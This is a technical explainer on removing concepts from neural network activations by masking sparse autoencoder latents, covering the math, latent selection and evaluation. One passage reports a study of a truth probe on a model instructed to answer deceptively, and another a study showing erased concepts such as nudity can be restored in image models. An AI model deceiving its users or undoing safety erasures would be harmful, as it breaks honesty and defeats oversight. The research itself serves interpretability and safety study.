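# Removing a concept from model activations by masking sparse autoencoder latents

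## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does removing a concept mean?

Masked reconstruction removes a concept from a neural network's internal computations while the network runs. It uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the first network's internal state as a sum of a few components. Many of these components correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic, a language or a kind of object. A researcher finds the components tied to the unwanted concept, sets them to zero and lets the network continue with the rest. Researchers have tried this method and close variants to debias image embeddings, remove spurious cues from classifiers, make language models unlearn hazardous knowledge and keep chosen objects out of generated images.

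### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many image models divide a picture into patches. Each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token or patch, or sometimes one for the whole input.

In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the activation that matters most here is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes an output and adds it back, so information stays there until a later layer deletes it. An edit to the stream at one layer therefore reaches every later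 layer, but any of those layers can write a removed concept back.

The usual justification for subtracting a concept from a vector is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The further an activation extends along the direction for "French text", the more strongly the model represents that the text is French. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) pairs this with the superposition hypothesis: a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Superposition would also explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Switching off such a neuron disturbs all of those concepts, which makes single neurons poorly suited to removing just one.

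Directions that are not at right angles overlap, so measuring or deleting one concept can also pick up part of another. Suppose that, in two dimensions, "female" points along (1, 0) and "long hair" along (0.6, 0.8). A picture with five units of long hair and none of female has the activation (3, 4). It scores 3 along the "female" direction, although "female" is absent. Deleting everything along that direction leaves (0, 4), which scores 3.2 for long hair instead of 5. In real models, most pairs of concepts overlap much less, but there are a great many pairs.

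### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to recover the separate concepts from the mixed vector. It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned biases, and σ is a non-linear function that makes most entries of z zero. (Some versions also subtract a bias from x before encoding, which doesn't affect what follows.) Each entry zᵢ of the code is called a latent, or in many papers a feature. The average number of non-zero latents per input is the SAE's L0. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average.

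Three choices of σ are common, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set them side by side:

- ReLU keeps positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest inputs and zeroes the rest, which fixes the number of active latents in advance.
- JumpReLU passes an input through unchanged if it exceeds a learned positive threshold, and otherwise outputs zero.

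Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss of the form

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises codes with too much activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Without pressure towards sparsity, the SAE could reproduce its inputs well and still not separate the concepts in them, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. With ReLU, S is usually the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' absolute values. This penalty pulls every active latent towards zero, so the SAE systematically underestimates how much of a direction is present. An edit that subtracts only the underestimated amount leaves some of the direction behind. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid the problem by penalising the number of active latents directly, and TopK needs no penalty.

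For removal, the most useful way to write the decoder is as a sum:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a column of D, the decoder direction of latent i. Terms with zᵢ = 0 drop out, so the reconstruction is a fixed bias plus a few decoder directions, each scaled by its latent. Masking is possible because the reconstruction is a sum, so setting a latent to zero removes only that latent's term.

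The encoder has its own direction for each latent, the row eᵢ of E, which determines how strongly the latent responds to an activation. This direction need not equal the decoder direction dᵢ. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) initializes the encoder as the decoder's transpose, so each pair starts aligned, but training can move them apart.

A latent's encoder direction has good reason to differ from its decoder direction. In the toy case, the decoder direction (1, 0) is right for writing "female" into an activation, but it is a bad detector because it also responds to long hair. The direction (1, −0.75) is a better detector, scoring 0 on the long-haired picture (3, 4) and 2 on an activation that contains only two units of "female". When there are more concepts than dimensions, no set of detectors can cancel every overlap this way, so small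 false readings remain. The thresholds in TopK and JumpReLU remove many of them.

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tried to remove gender from the image embeddings of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Projecting out an axis built from encoder directions gave less skewed search results than projecting out one built from decoder directions.

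The sum never matches the activation perfectly. The difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error, so that every activation splits into three parts:

x = bias + active decoder directions + reconstruction error

In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. This remainder can contain information that the model uses, including part of the concept someone wants to remove, and masking latents cannot remove that part. Anyone editing the activations therefore has to decide whether to keep the remainder or discard it.

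Training also does not specify which concepts the SAE should find. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a latent, which is a number that the encoder computes, from a concept, which is a description in a person's words. Somebody has to establish afterwards that the latent tracks the concept. The match is often good, but sometimes the concept that a latent tracks changes from one text to another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens in the small language model Gemma 2 2B. One pair of these seemed to separate facts about casinos from talk of finding a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Masking such a latent would remove different things from different inputs.

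### Three meanings of "removed"

Researchers use different tests to support claims that they have removed a concept. Some researchers show that a probe can no longer predict the concept from the activations, some that the concept no longer affects the model's behavior, and others that a finished output, such as a search ranking or an image, no longer reflects it.

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and classifies a concept as present if the sum exceeds a threshold. Researchers train it on activations from inputs labelled for the concept, and its accuracy on new inputs indicates how easily a linear classifier can recover the concept. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) describes erasing a protected attribute from image embeddings by removing directions until the probe does no better than chance.

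Whether a concept appears to have been removed depends on which probe is used to test for it. A probe trained before the edit may fail only because the edit shifted the activations, while a new probe trained on the edited activations might still find the concept. High accuracy can also be misleading, because a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) mentions a standard check for this, which is to give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those too.

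Testing whether a model acts on a concept requires observing its behaviour. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), for example, successfully ablating the concept "dog" should make a captioning model describe pictures of dogs inaccurately. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method of linear erasure, notes that a model can use a concept only if its hidden states carry information about it. Erasing all of that information would therefore stop the model from using the concept, provided that no other route carries it past the edit. But a failed linear probe does not show that all of this information is gone, because later layers are non-linear and may detect what a linear probe misses.

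A model may carry a concept that it never uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE latents by how closely their decoder directions aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists. They then subtracted groups of latents from the residual stream. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing groups of the same size that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random latents flipped 1 per cent. Yet the probe-only latents changed the probe's reading the most, by 24 per cent against 5 per cent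 for the shared ones, so choosing latents by their effect on the probe alone would have missed those that most affected the model's answers.

This result comes from one probe on one task, but other studies have found similar results. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that, in two smaller models, the features behind a probe's score overlap little with those that drive generation. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Elazar and colleagues in which removing a decodable property often left the model's predictions unchanged.

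Many users care only about the output. Bărbălau and colleagues evaluate their debiasing on image search by comparing the share of each gender among the retrieved pictures with its share in the whole dataset. In image generation, the natural test is whether a classifier still finds the unwanted object in the picture.

An edit that passes a probe test may still leave the concept in the model's output. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) tried to remove 20 kinds of object, one at a time, from images generated by SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model. For each object, Baker multiplied a few SAE latents by a negative factor, which is a stronger edit than zeroing them. Baker chose the weakest factor that left a linear probe detecting the object in at most 5 per cent of the image patches where it had detected it before. On average, only 67.6 per cent of the generated images lost the object. Baker attributes this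 to the probe checking only one block of the network, since later blocks and the text prompt can restore what the edit removed. A cap on the factor may also explain some of the failures, because it could have kept some objects from meeting the 5 per cent target. When Baker chose the factor by scoring generated images instead, the average rose to 82.7 per cent.

An output without the concept does not prove that the concept has left the model. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested image models that other methods had edited to stop drawing a given concept. Adding a few fixed directions to the activations brought some concepts back, mostly objects and nudity, with the prompt and the edited weights unchanged. Because the directions came from the unedited model, they carried information about the concept. The result therefore shows that the edited model can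 still respond to such a direction, but not how much of the concept it had kept on its own.

### Two costs

Removing a concept by any of these standards is easy if nothing else has to be preserved. Baker points out that replacing an image with noise removes every object from it. A removal result therefore means little without two further measurements.

Removing a concept can damage general performance. A language model may predict text less well, a classifier may make more mistakes, or an image may lose quality. To guard against this, Tiwari and colleagues checked that the edited model still gave a valid "True" or "False" every time, so that a flipped answer could not be explained by the model failing to answer properly.

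The other is damage to particular attributes that should have survived. After removing one object, Baker measures whether the other 19 objects and the 50 artistic styles remain recognisable. Overall accuracy can hide this damage, because an edit may ruin a small group of cases while barely changing the average. Bărbălau and colleagues therefore form groups from combinations such as "female, blonde hair" and report the classifier's score on the group where it does worst.

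## How does masked reconstruction work, step by step?

Masked reconstruction edits the model's activations without changing its weights. The researcher attaches a hook, a short piece of code that intercepts the activation at a chosen layer and passes an edited version to the next layer. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) note in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* that the original knowledge stays in the weights, so the edit helps only where users cannot switch the hook off, such as when they access the model through a company's interface.

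The hook works in four steps:

1. It encodes the activation x with the SAE, which gives the code z.
2. It sets zᵢ to zero for every latent i in a set M, which the researcher has chosen beforehand because its latents track the unwanted concept.
3. It decodes.
4. It passes the result to the rest of the model.

Researchers differ over what to decode at step 3, and this decides what the next layer receives.

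### The replacement form and the subtraction form

In the replacement form, the hook decodes the whole masked code, and the result r takes the place of the activation:

r = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the latents outside M

In the subtraction form, the hook decodes only the chosen latents and takes their contribution away from the original activation:

s = x − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the latents in M

A short derivation gives the gap between r and s. Dropping the terms in M from the unmasked reconstruction x̂ gives r:

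r = x̂ − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the latents in M

When we subtract r from s, the sums cancel:

s − r = x − x̂

The right-hand side is the reconstruction error. It doesn't depend on M, so the replacement form drops the entire error and the subtraction form keeps it, no matter how many latents the researcher masks.

In a three-dimensional example, the activation is x = (3, 2, 0.5), two latents are active and all biases are zero. Latent 1 tracks the unwanted concept, with decoder direction d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and value 1.5. Latent 2 tracks something else, with d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and value 2.

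- Reconstruction: 1.5d₁ + 2d₂ = (2.7, 1.6, 0)
- Reconstruction error: (3, 2, 0.5) − (2.7, 1.6, 0) = (0.3, 0.4, 0.5)
- Latent 1 masked, replacement form: 2d₂ = (1.2, 1.6, 0)
- Latent 1 masked, subtraction form: (3, 2, 0.5) − (1.5, 0, 0) = (1.5, 2, 0.5)

The two results differ by the SAE's reconstruction error, (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), as the derivation requires. This error is half a unit of d₂ plus a third coordinate that neither latent covers. The SAE recovered only 2 of the activation's 2.5 units of the other concept and missed the third coordinate completely. None of the error belongs to the unwanted concept, so subtraction gives exactly the right answer in this example, while replacement weakens the other concept by a fifth and deletes the third coordinate.

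The comparison changes if the SAE also underestimates the unwanted concept. Suppose it had set latent 1 to 1.2 instead of 1.5. Replacement would still return (1.2, 1.6, 0), which contains none of the concept. Subtraction would return (1.8, 2, 0.5), which still contains 0.3 units of the concept because subtraction keeps the reconstruction error.

### Other ways to compute the subtraction

Some published procedures compute the same vector as the subtraction formula using different steps. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) describes a procedure that first stores the reconstruction error, then encodes the residual stream, zeroes one latent, decodes the rest and adds the stored error back. The result is r + (x − x̂), which equals s. The experiment tested how ablating a latent at one layer changes the latents at the next. Without the stored error, the SAE's inaccuracy would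 also have changed them.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, instead decode both the edited code and the original code, then add the difference to the activation. They edit a latent at image patches and turn the edited patches back into a picture to find out what the latent represents. They call it naive to use the decoded edited code directly, because the SAE's errors would then alter the picture too. Decoding twice also cancels the bias c. If only the chosen latents are decoded, the bias has to be left out by hand, or the hook will subtract it from every activation.

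Researchers often train SAEs on normalised activations, so the hook must convert each latent's contribution back to the original scale. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) gives the SAE (η − μ)/α as input, where η is the vision model's original vector, μ is the average vector over the training images and α measures the typical spread around that average. A latent's contribution to the original vector is then αzᵢdᵢ, so with α = 2, a latent of value 1.5 contributes 3dᵢ. If the hook subtracts contributions from the original vector, it doesn't need μ, but if it replaces that vector with the decoded one, it must multiply the decoded vector by α and add μ.

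### One name for both forms

A method's name is not a reliable guide to which form the researchers computed. Bărbălau and colleagues compare their projection method with a baseline called "Masked Reconstruction". In their introduction, they describe conventional masking as yielding a weighted combination of decoder weights, which fits the replacement form. In their appendix, however, they define the baseline as the original embedding minus the reconstruction of the selected latents, which is the subtraction form. They call this the standard procedure for dealing with the SAE's reconstruction error. Tiwari and colleagues use the same formula on the residual stream and call it "feature ablation".

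Published accounts disagree about how SAeUron, an image-generation method, edits activations. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) presents it as a way to edit latents inside a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that starts from noise and removes it over many steps. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) compares edits that shift the original activation with edits that overwrite it with the decoded code. It groups SAeUron with the overwriting methods, along with SAEmnesia, a later method of Cassano's. But Cywiński and Deja write that they decode the edited code while "preserving the error term", which would make SAeUron a subtraction method.

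*SAeUron*'s pseudocode leaves the form of the reconstruction unclear. It adds the unedited code minus the edited code to the decoded vector, but a code has one entry per latent and the decoded vector has one entry per activation dimension, so the two cannot be added. Decoding the difference first would not help, because that would restore what the edit removed. The pseudocode should most likely add the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The documentation of a third-party implementation, eval-learn's *SAeUron*, also describes a "residual correction" after decoding. Finding out which form produced a particular SAeUron result would require checking the code used for it.

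### When no chosen latent fires

The forms differ most clearly on inputs unrelated to the concept. If every latent in M is already zero, the subtraction form returns x exactly, while the replacement form returns x̂ and so still alters the activation.

Without the concept, the activation in the earlier example is (1.5, 2, 0.5). If the SAE again sets latent 2 to 2 and leaves latent 1 at zero, subtraction leaves the activation unchanged. Replacement turns it into (1.2, 1.6, 0), the same vector replacement produced when the concept was present.

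A latent for a specific concept is inactive on most inputs, so a replacement hook does much of its damage on text or images that don't contain the concept. If a model gets worse after masking in the replacement form, either the masking or the SAE's inaccuracy may be the cause. To tell which, an experimenter needs another run in which the hook decodes the full, unmasked code. The subtraction form doesn't need this extra run because the original model already serves as the control.

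### Why a masked latent can fire again

A latent set to zero in the code may still be active when the edited activation is passed through the encoder again. Decoder directions overlap, so the masked latent's encoder direction may respond to the remaining terms.

Suppose latent 1 has the encoder direction e₁ = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the required value of 1.5 on x. Its value is then 0.6 on the replacement result (1.2, 1.6, 0), all of it from latent 2's term, and 0.75 on the subtraction result (1.5, 2, 0.5), where the reconstruction error adds 0.15. Latent 1 fires again in both cases, even though the mask removed its entire contribution.

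Now suppose that e₁ = (1, −0.75, 0), which corrects for the overlap between the two concepts. This direction also gives 1.5 on x, but it gives 0 on both edited activations, so the latent stays inactive.

For a single masked latent in the subtraction form, there is a simple rule. The edit moves the activation by −z₁d₁, so the encoder's reading falls from z₁ to

z₁(1 − e₁·d₁)

With ReLU, the latent fires again whenever e₁·d₁ is below 1. The two encoder directions above have e₁·d₁ = 0.5 and e₁·d₁ = 1, which give the readings of 0.75 and 0. With JumpReLU, the latent fires again only if the remaining value also exceeds its threshold. With TopK, masking leaves one of the k places empty, and a second encoding fills it with the next strongest latent, which may track something close to the unwanted concept.

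A latent that fires again is therefore weak evidence that the edit failed. It may be responding to a different concept that overlaps with the removed one, as in the example, or to part of the removed concept that remained in the reconstruction error.

### What can take the place of zero

The hook can also give a chosen latent some new value z′ᵢ other than zero. In the subtraction form the edited activation then becomes

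s = x + Σ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ, summed over the latents in M

and in the replacement form the hook decodes the code with the new values in it. The table applies several choices, in the subtraction form, to the two activations from the example, which differ only in the unwanted concept.

| New value of latent 1 | Activation with the concept | Activation without it |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | (3, 2, 0.5) | (1.5, 2, 0.5) |
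| Zero | (1.5, 2, 0.5) | (1.5, 2, 0.5) |
| The latent's mean, here 0.1 | (1.6, 2, 0.5) | (1.6, 2, 0.5) |
| Half its value | (2.25, 2, 0.5) | (1.5, 2, 0.5) |
| Its value times −1 | (0, 2, 0.5) | (1.5, 2, 0.5) |
| −20 wherever it fires | (−18.5, 2, 0.5) | (1.5, 2, 0.5) |

Setting the masked latents to **zero** makes the two activations identical and leaves none of the concept in either. Li points out that this method also has no strength parameter to tune.

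Setting the latent to its **mean** also makes the two edited activations identical. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines this edit as moving the latent to a fixed reference value at each position. No probe could tell the edited activations apart, so this counts as removal by the probe standard, but the model still receives a little of the concept, even on inputs that had none. That can be reasonable for a latent that is active on most tokens, where zero would be an unusual value. The choice of inputs to average over matters because a mean taken only over inputs that contain the concept would add the concept to every edited activation.

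**A scaled-down value** weakens the concept without removing it, so the two activations remain distinguishable. Gu and colleagues multiply the latent by a factor γ, which changes the activation by (γ − 1)zᵢdᵢ. Setting γ = 1 leaves the activation unchanged, γ = 0 is ordinary masking, and a negative γ subtracts more than masking does. They use a range of factors, including some above 1, to compare what the picture gains and loses.

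**A negative value** removes more than the SAE's estimate of the concept. ReLU and JumpReLU latents never fall below zero, so the decoder was never trained on negative values. But if the SAE underestimates the concept, a slightly negative value can remove the remainder. In the case where the SAE estimated 1.2 units instead of 1.5, setting the latent to −0.3 gives exactly (1.5, 2, 0.5). Any lower value adds the opposite direction to the activation.

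In the last row of the table, the edit increases the distance between the two activations from 1.5 to 20 units, because the hook pushes only the one in which the latent fires. A new probe trained on the edited activations could detect the concept more easily than before, even if the model no longer acts on it. Strong negative values can therefore pass a test of behaviour or output, but they are a poor way to delete information.

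Researchers set latents to negative values in several ways. Farrell and colleagues found that zeroing latents was ineffective for unlearning biology knowledge. They mainly clamp a latent to a fixed negative number wherever it fires and leave it at zero elsewhere. They also tried multiplying the latent by a negative constant and clamping it to a negative multiple of its highest activation in the dataset. They suggest that the encoder may only detect the topic, and that the large added vector then disrupts the model. In one of their two models, random decoder directions worked about as well as the real ones, which suggests that the method disrupts the model more than it removes the knowledge.

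In Cywiński and Deja's method, the hook edits a latent only where its value exceeds its average over a validation set, so faint activity stays unchanged. It multiplies the value by a negative factor and by the latent's average on images of the concept. With a factor of −1, a concept average of 2 and a current value of 3, the new value is −6. The rule therefore changes latents that usually fire strongly on the concept much more than those that fire weakly.

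Cassano and colleagues also test an edit that doesn't depend on the latent's exact value. They shift the activation by a fixed multiple of the concept's decoder direction at every patch where a concept latent exceeds its average. The researcher sets the size of the shift, so the SAE's encoder only determines which patches to edit.

Another drawback of fixed values is that their effect depends on how the SAE is scaled. If you divide a decoder direction by some factor and multiply the matching encoder weights and bias by the same factor, every contribution zᵢdᵢ stays the same. Li uses such rescaled copies as a sanity check on a method for comparing SAEs. Zeroing a latent has the same effect in the original and the copy, but clamping it to −20 doesn't. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction.

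### Which layers

Most of these studies edit a single layer, and the choice of layer affects what the edit can achieve. Bărbălau and colleagues edit CLIP's final image embedding, so no later layer can restore the concept. Farrell and colleagues edit the residual stream in the middle of one language model (layer 9 of 18) and near the start of another (layer 3), so many later layers could restore it. Cywiński and Deja place the SAE between two blocks of the diffusion model. They switch off blocks one at a time to see which matters most for objects and which for styles, then choose one block for each.

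In a language model, tokens influence each other only through attention. Editing an earlier token's activations after the last attention layer therefore cannot change what the model writes next.

Editing several layers gives the hook more chances to remove a concept that returns, but the edits interact. When a hook writes the SAE's reconstruction back at each selected layer, the SAE at a later layer receives an activation changed by earlier replacements, which can differ from the activations it was trained on. *ReSAE* (2026) describes this problem and proposes training each later SAE only on the part of the activation that a linear map cannot predict from the previous selected layer. During the edited run, the hook computes that prediction from the previous layer's reconstruction, so much of the upstream change cancels before it reaches the SAE.

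Reconstruction errors do not accumulate with subtraction hooks, because each hook leaves the error in the activation. But each hook should compute its latents from the current activation, after the earlier edits. If the hooks used latents stored from an unedited run, each would also subtract the amounts that earlier hooks had already removed.

### Which tokens

Li subtracts the latent's contribution from every token of the edited layer, while Guo and colleagues subtract it from every token except the first. Guo and colleagues also show why looking only at the last token, where a language model produces its answer, is risky. A latent that never fires there can still affect the answer if it fires on an earlier token and attention carries the information forward. A probe that reads only the last token would wrongly predict that masking such a latent has no effect.

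In images, the edit can be limited to the patches where the latent fires most strongly. Gu and colleagues rank the patches by the latent's activation and edit only the smallest set that accounts for at least 80 per cent of the total, with a minimum of four patches. They leave the other patches unedited so that weak activations there do not cause unintended changes to the image. If the same restriction were used for removal, it would leave up to a fifth of the latent's activation in place.

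Diffusion models generate their output over many denoising steps. In SAeUron, each edited layer holds a 16 by 16 grid of activations, and the hook processes all 256 at every step. The set M can change between steps because Cywiński and Deja score the latents separately for each step.

The generator also makes two predictions per step, one with the text prompt and one without, and combines them to follow the prompt more closely. In SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja pass the activations behind both predictions through the SAE, although they trained it only on activations from the prediction that uses the prompt. The eval-learn version of SAeUron edits only those activations, so the two programs can apply different edits to the same image.

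## How are the latents to be masked chosen?

Researchers usually choose the set M by scoring every latent for the unwanted concept and masking the few with the highest scores. Scoring methods differ in what they measure and in the data they need.

### Comparing how latents fire

The simplest score counts how often a latent fires. Farrell and colleagues compare a "forget" set of texts related to bioweapons with a "retain" set of Wikipedia text. For each latent and each set D, they compute

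fᵢ(D) = share of tokens in D on which zᵢ > 0

One method discards latents that fire too often on the retain set, for example on more than 1 per cent of tokens, then selects the N remaining latents that fire most often on the forget set. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses the same procedure with a much stricter cutoff of 0.01 per cent. Neither version needs labels on individual tokens, but the choice of retain set matters. If the retain set is general text, a latent for harmless cell biology will rarely fire on it, so that latent can pass the filter and be masked along with those for hazardous material.

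Counting also ignores how strongly a latent fires. For example, one of Farrell and colleagues' latents, which responds to text about natural selection and adaptation, reaches an activation of 10.88 on the bioweapons benchmark but only 2.6 on ordinary web text. A count treats both as "active".

Cywiński and Deja use average values instead. If C is a set of images that show the concept and N a set that does not, their score is

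scoreᵢ = μᵢ(C) / Σⱼ μⱼ(C) − μᵢ(N) / Σⱼ μⱼ(N)

where μᵢ is the average value of latent i on a set and the sums run over all latents. Each fraction is the latent's share of the total activity. Suppose the total is 100 on images of the concept and 50 on the others. A general-purpose latent that averages 10 and 5 has the larger raw difference, but it scores zero because its share is 10 per cent both times. A latent that averages 2 and 0 scores 0.02. The data are images generated from 80 prompts per object or 20 per style.

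*PEAK* (2026) looks for latents that stay prominent throughout denoising. It scores each latent by multiplying its activation strength by its consistency across steps, then excludes latents that are also important for other prompts. PEAK uses the selected latents to fine-tune the image model, so the model needs no hook afterwards.

An average can miss a difference in the spread of values. For this reason Stylist, a method from novelty detection that Bărbălau and colleagues apply to SAEs, compares whole distributions:

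scoreᵢ = average over pairs of groups (a, b) of W(Pᵢₐ, Pᵢᵦ)

Pᵢₐ is the distribution of latent i's values in group a, such as pictures of women. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two samples of equal size, you sort both and average the gaps between values of the same rank. The samples (0, 0, 6, 6) and (3, 3, 3, 3) have the same mean, but their distance is 3. Stylist needs images labelled by group, and it assumes the groups differ mainly in the attribute to be removed. If the women in the sample have blonde hair more often than the men, a latent for blonde hair will also score high.

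Bărbălau and colleagues also tried to replace the labels with text. They used CLIP to score how well each image matched prompts such as "a photo of a male", then ranked latents by the correlation between their values and these scores. The ranking did not pick out the relevant latents.

### Using a probe

A third option in the same study is to train a linear probe to predict the attribute from all the latents, then rank the latents by the absolute value of their weights, |wᵢ|. The probe needs the same labelled images as Stylist, but it fits all the weights jointly, so the weight is divided among latents that carry the same information. If two latents always have equal values, the usual penalty on large weights splits the weight equally between them, and both can rank below a less informative latent that has no duplicate.

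Bărbălau and colleagues found that no method was always best. Stylist beat the probe on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, but lost to it on FairFace, another set of faces. All three of their methods read the encoder's output before the JumpReLU threshold. A latent can therefore rank high because of differences below its threshold, where JumpReLU already sets its value to zero and masking it changes nothing.

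None of these scores takes account of what a latent adds to the activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, bring in the decoder direction. They train the probe on the activations instead of the latents and compute an attribution score:

Iᵢ = (dᵢ · P)(mean of zᵢ on positives − mean of zᵢ on negatives)

P is the probe's weight vector, so dᵢ · P is how much one unit of the latent raises the probe's output. The second factor is zero for latents that fire equally on both classes. When the probe is applied directly to the SAE's output, the probe's output is a constant plus the sum of zᵢ(dᵢ · P), so masking latent i narrows the average gap between positives and negatives by exactly Iᵢ. If the probe is applied at a later layer, the score is an approximation and computing it requires gradients.

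The result depends on the probe. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the "female" latent has the decoder direction (1, 0) and the "long hair" latent has (0.6, 0.8). Suppose they average 1.5 and 2 units higher, respectively, on pictures of women. With the probe (1, 0), the scores are 1.5 and 1.2, so long hair looks almost as relevant as gender. With the probe (1, −0.75), the scores are 1.5 and 0.

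### Reading what activates a latent

A person can also look at the inputs that activate a latent most and decide what it represents. This is too slow for a whole SAE, so people usually review only a shortlist of latents chosen by a score. Unlike training a probe for the unwanted concept, this review doesn't require labels for that concept. In SHIFT, a method for removing spurious cues from a classifier, a person reviews the latents that most affect the classifier and removes those unrelated to its task.

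Karvonen and colleagues automate this with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It receives the five text passages that activate the latent most, out of 10,000 random web samples, and the five tokens that the latent promotes most. It then rates the latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The model often gave 0 to related latents, so they count any score of 1 or more as a match. They checked the ratings against 60 examples they had labelled by hand. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, which is moderate at best. The passages also include only the latent's strongest activations, so the model can miss a second meaning that appears at lower values.

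### Why the rankings disagree

A latent can predict a concept perfectly and still have no effect on the model's output. Suppose two latents always have the same value, but the next layer reads only the second. Scores based on firing rank them equally, yet masking the first does nothing. More data of the same kind cannot separate them, because their values never differ in it. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary inputs show how a model responds only along the directions in which its activations naturally vary, while an edit can move them in other directions.

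Their remedy is to use the gradient g of the model's output, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activation. The predicted effect of zeroing latent i is

−Σ zᵢ(dᵢ · g), summed over the edited tokens and averaged over prompts

This has the same structure as the attribution score but uses the model's own output instead of a probe. It takes one backward pass per prompt. In tests on four language models, it predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of the ablations that had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe were right in 17 to 35 per cent, partly because the probe often predicted no change.

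In an example chosen for its contrast, Gemma 2 9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter of the size. But the gradient is a local estimate, and it failed for most latents when Guo and colleagues pushed them to five times their highest observed activation. It is therefore a better guide to zeroing than to strong negative clamping.

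Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, similarly distinguish latents that detect something in the input from latents that drive the output. They list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt and measure how much the highest-ranked token on the list gains in rank and probability. One latent in layer 8 of the model activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. A latent in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

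Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the network, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. Dropping latents with low output scores raised the steering result at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 on AxBench, a steering benchmark. Steering adds a latent's decoder direction whether or not the latent fires, but masking can only remove what the latent contributes, so a good latent for masking must fire on the concept as well as affect the output.

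Selection by correlation can even pick latents that work against the concept. Shi and colleagues warn that adding such latents to an unedited image model can destroy the concept. They propose keeping a latent only if adding it moves the image towards the concept, as judged by an independent classifier. They tried this screen in a side study but did not use it for their main results.

Choosing latents by their effect alone has the opposite problem, because a latent with a large effect may carry much more than the concept. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that latents aligned with one dominant direction, along which activations vary most, distort importance rankings. Excluding them removes less than 4 per cent of the active latents. In GPT-2, ablating one of the top 50 latents then raises prediction loss by an average of 0.0130, down from 0.0966. Most of the apparent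 importance therefore came from latents that the model needs for text in general.

Latents can also combine concepts. Bărbălau and colleagues argue that their SAE has no pure "male" or "female" latents, only mixtures like "human + male" and "human + female". Masking one of these also removes the human part, including features such as hair, because a mask can only keep or drop a whole latent. A weighted difference of the two latents' directions would cancel the shared part.

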